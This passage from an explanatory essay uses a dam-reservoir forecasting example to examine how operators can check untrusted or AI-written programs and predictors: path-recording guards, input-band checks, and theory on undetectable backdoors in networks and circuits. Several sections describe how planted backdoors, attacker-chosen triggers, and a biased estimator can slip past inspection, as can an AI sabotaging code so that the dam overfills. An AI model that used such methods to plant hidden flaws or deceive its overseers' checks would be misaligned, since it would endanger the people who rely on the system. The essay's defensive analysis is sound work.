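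An automatic gate needs the most assurance, because nobody checks for false forecasts before they take effect, and a planner's search may find settings where the program is wrong. LawZero intends its predictor for this use. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes to allow an action only if the predictor is confident that the probability of harm is below a threshold. He concedes that his guarantees hold only in the limit of ever more data and computing power, and that designers must prevent the supervised agents from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. At the dam, an operational control could be a float that opens a spillway at a fixed water level, whatever the program predicts.

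The operator can also use the program only to block settings, while still requiring her existing method to approve each one. A forecast that understates the flood then does no more harm than having no program, as long as she does not relax the old method because she has the new one. A forecast that overstates the flood still wastes water. She also gains less, because she can no longer use the program to justify keeping water that the old method would release.

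### Withholding forecasts on untested paths

Code allows a further safeguard while the program is in use. A program can record which way it went at every choice on the way to an answer. The operator saves these paths during the tests. Afterwards, a short wrapper returns a forecast only if that day's path is on the list:

```python
def guarded(day, tested_paths):
    forecast, path = run_and_record(day)
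    return forecast if path in tested_paths else None
```

The original reservoir program has three paths: a day without thaw, a thaw that leaves some snow, and a thaw that melts all of it. The program with the false runoff rule has more, because it treats heavy rain on deep snow separately. No test day met that condition, so on the dangerous day the wrapper returns no forecast and the operator falls back on her old method. Suppose she then releases 20 million cubic metres instead of 5 million. The true storage reaches 190 million instead of 205 million, and the reservoir holds. Nobody had to notice the false rule beforehand, so the safeguard is especially useful for long programs in which people have not examined every untested branch.

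The drawback is that the wrapper gives no forecast on some days. If a path occurs on a share q of days, 2,000 random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − q)^2000, and the wrapper will then refuse to forecast on a share q of later days. The expected share of days refused because of that path is therefore q(1 − q)^2000, which peaks at about 0.018% when q is about 1 in 2,000. For a program with eight paths, the operator can expect refusals on at most 0.15% of days, or about one day in 680.

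That average is low because most days are ordinary. The program refuses on unusual days, when she most wants a forecast and when releasing water as a precaution costs most. It also refuses more often if she requires more than one test for each path. To conclude with 95% confidence that a path gives wrong forecasts on fewer than 5% of its days, she needs 59 correct test days on it. If seven of the eight paths each occur on 2% of days, each gets about 40 of the 2,000 tests, and the program would refuse on 14% of days. She can reduce the refusals by choosing extra test days for the rarer paths.

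Ten-day forecasts have far too many paths for 2,000 tests to cover, so the wrapper should check each day's step separately. With refusals on 0.15% of days, about 1.5% of ten-day forecasts would then be incomplete.

A path check cannot detect a false formula on a tested path. It also cannot detect a missing rule, and neither can branch coverage. On the dangerous day, the program without the fast-melt rule takes the same path as on a day of ordinary thaw. Hundreds of test days took that path, so the wrapper lets the output of 185 million through.

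Recording the inputs as well as the paths would help. The operator can divide rain, snow and temperature into five bands each and have the wrapper withhold the forecast when a day's combination of bands matches no test day. If no test day had both heavy rain and deep snow, the wrapper withholds the forecast on the dangerous day, even though the rule is missing. By the same calculation as before, 125 combinations lead to withheld forecasts on at most 2.3% of days. Ten inputs would produce almost 10 million combinations, and the operator would get few forecasts. The formula can still be wrong for some days within a tested combination.

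### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Computer scientists have studied the theoretical limits of such checks, mostly for neural networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network may do well on a random sample of applicants and still contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse its decisions by changing an application very slightly.

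They define two kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only submit inputs and observe outputs can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even when given the network's complete description, including every connection weight. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

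The black-box result applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The white-box result is stronger but covers only two ways of training networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, as cryptographers believe. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method, and interferes only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

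In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) strengthen these results for a restricted class of deep networks. They prove that the altered and honest versions are so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can do at least as well as someone with it.

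For some kinds of network, nobody can establish that the trainer was honest, even with complete access to the weights. This limit on inspection applies to the dam, even though these backdoors need a person to alter the input and nobody can alter the weather over a catchment.

### Which functions a defender can protect

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to decide whether a function's answer for one particular input is suspicious. This is easier than judging the whole function, and a run-time check has to make the same decision.

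They define the problem as a game. An attacker chooses an original function, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs. One input, called the trigger, is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability. She can read the function in full and must tell which one she has. A class of functions is defendable if some strategy is almost always right, whatever the attacker does. It is efficiently defendable if such a strategy also runs in polynomial time when ε is small enough.

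With unlimited computing power, whether defence is possible depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Simple classes have a low VC dimension. Defence is possible if ε, the fraction of inputs with altered answers, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender repeatedly learns a function from a small sample of the given function's answers, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and each sample contains 2,000 inputs, only about 18% of the samples include an altered answer, so most votes come from clean samples.

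For a defender with realistic computing power, the kind of function matters more. Every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is also efficiently defendable. A decision tree applies one yes-or-no test after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, decision trees can be defended even faster, because the defender only has to count the tests.

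Suppose the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one. Inputs that give the same replies to all these questions make up at least 2^−(*a* + *b*) of the total, and the two trees give different answers on every one of them. If the trees may differ on at most 2^−40 of inputs, about one in a trillion, then *a* + *b* must be at least 40, so one of the two paths has at least 20 questions. In an original tree with 100 leaves, a random input has at most a 100 × 2^−20 chance, or about 1 in 10,000, of taking a path that long. A defender who rejects every answer that took 20 or more questions will therefore seldom be wrong. If the trees may differ on one input in a million, the same argument gives a threshold of 10 questions and an error of up to 10%. The check therefore works better for rarer flaws, which random testing is less likely to find.

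Christiano and colleagues prove that general circuits, networks of simple logical operations that can carry out any computation of limited size, are not efficiently defendable if two assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that do the same thing. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

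The question is still open for Boolean formulas, which are simpler than general circuits. Checking whether any part of a formula receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss an alteration. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on a single input, although every part of the altered one receives only common combinations. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that receives an unusual combination, which is a reason for the operator to have a computer simplify a program before she records its paths.

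### Who chooses the trigger

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An AI that sabotages the code to make the dam overfill chooses the day itself, so the operator cannot rely on those guarantees. Christiano and colleagues see a similar gap between their game and an AI that behaves well only during training.

They explain why chance is needed with a very simple class of functions, each of which singles out exactly one input. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, it could choose the one that singles out the trigger. The altered function would then single out some other input and treat the trigger as ordinary. The attacker would have removed a true exception instead of adding a false one, and the defender could not tell. The reservoir example has the same symmetry. Fast melt is a true exception for heavy rain on deep snow and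 the drop in runoff is a false one, but the form of the program does not show which is real.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) assumes the reverse, that nature determines the truth and the attacker chooses the input. This suits the dam better. The method computes the answer in a way that avoids the flaw, without trying to find it. The paper's introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a clock face and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. Each of the three steps gives the program a random problem, so the chance of any error is at most 45%. After many repetitions with new values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

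This works because addition has a simple structure that links each answer to many others. The 2024 proofs cover cases where the truth is close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain other simple functions, and they don't require access to the program's source code. They make assumptions only about the truth, so they hold even if the program was written maliciously.

A simplified version of the method, applied to the reservoir, uses two ordinary days at 5 degrees on deep snow. The program predicts an inflow of 25 million cubic metres with 40 millimetres of rain and 10 million without rain. If inflow rises in a straight line with rain, 80 millimetres must give 2 × 25 − 10 = 40 million, and storage reaches 185 million. All four programs that keep or drop the two exceptions give the operator this figure, because they agree on ordinary days. The method removes the false rule from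 a program that contains it, but it also removes fast melt from the correct program, which predicted storage of 205 million. This is consistent with what Goldwasser and colleagues promise, which is an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker cannot influence, though not necessarily the true answer for a given day.

### Simple programs, tangled programs and networks

Circuits are code too, so an author that may write anything in a general programming language can write a program that is as hard to defend as any circuit, even though every line of it is part of the computation. A simple representation does help the operator, which supports the restrictions on form that she set at the start.

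A function that nobody can learn from examples may still be easy to defend if its exceptions are written where the defender can read them. Christiano and colleagues describe a class in which each function is random apart from a single special case. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the special case appears in each function's description, so the defender only has to compare it with the input. An operator can similarly check an input against a branch that reads "if rain exceeds 50 and snow exceeds 200".

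The negative result is also less of a threat to someone who can refuse a program. In the proof, the attacker scrambles both the original function and the altered one, so scrambling doesn't reveal which was altered. But an honest reservoir program doesn't need to be scrambled. If the operator receives 50 lines of code that a hydrologist can't follow, she can reject them without deciding whether they hide anything. Rejecting unreadable code is harder when the subject is so complicated that an honest theory would be unreadable too.

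A large neural network might give better forecasts on ordinary days, and she can test it in the same way as a program, but the other checks mostly fail. A network has no rules to delete one at a time. A common type of network has paths, because each unit is either on or off for a given input, but 1,000 units allow up to 2^1000 combinations, so a path check would probably refuse almost every new day. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that automated provers stall on networks with billions of parameters.

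How far to trust the network also depends on who trained it. If the operator trains a small one herself, using her own records and random numbers, no scheming author chooses its function, so its mistakes are accidental. She may reasonably trust it more than a tangled program from an author she suspects.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this distinction. It considers attackers who can influence a network only through false labels in its training data. Kaneko proves that if such an attacker can install a trigger condition, a defender with full access to the network and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct it. The training procedure learned the condition from the labels, so the defender can learn it by running the same procedure. The defender still needs examples that show when the trigger fires, which are hard to obtain if the trigger is rare.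 The proof does not cover an attacker who chooses the function directly, as an AI does when it writes a program.

### The causal model and the network behind it

LawZero expects any preferences of the estimator to be harder to hide because the generator has to state causes in a readable form. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an "information bottleneck" because predictions have to pass through the causal model. The variables get their meaning from ordinary words, which the system reuses in many contexts, so it cannot easily give a word a private meaning for one purpose.

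One objection is that the estimator is itself a neural network, and nobody can read the computations behind the probabilities it assigns to the causes. In the earlier example, the flood probability was 0.01 under the temperature theory and 0.60 under the rain theory. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of one half for the statement that rain speeds up melt, but a biased estimator reports 0.05. The flood probability is then calculated as 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04. That is below the operator's threshold of 0.05, so she approves the setting, even though the causal model is complete and correct and only one number is biased.

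But she can see that the estimator gives fast melt a 5% chance, and a hydrologist who considers it as likely as not will ask why. The operator can also ask what will happen on the sprinkled plot of snow. If the estimator gives rain little influence there too, the experiment may refute it. If it gives rain more influence on the plot than at the dam, she can ask what justifies the difference. Without a causal model, she would have seen only the final 0.04 and could not have questioned the steps behind it.

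The gain has limits. She can compare only some of the estimator's answers, and it may be consistent on those but biased on others, which brings back the problem of testing rare cases. The design also allows the estimator to answer questions directly, with no causal model to show its reasons. Words may also change meaning inside the system. Bengio argues against this but says he cannot completely rule it out, and he suggests comparing the system's use of words with that of an ordinary language model.

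The main reason to trust the estimator therefore has to be its training, which should never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. A user cannot confirm this with certainty from the finished network's weights, as the 2022 results on backdoors show for simpler networks. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the client supplies or several parties generate together. Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training alone.

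The weaker version of LawZero's claim is persuasive: a hidden goal is harder to keep when it has to show up in stated causes and visible probabilities. But the estimator is still harder to inspect than a short program. Until the operator has good evidence about how the estimator was trained, she can let its probabilities block a gate setting, but she should not approve one based on them alone.
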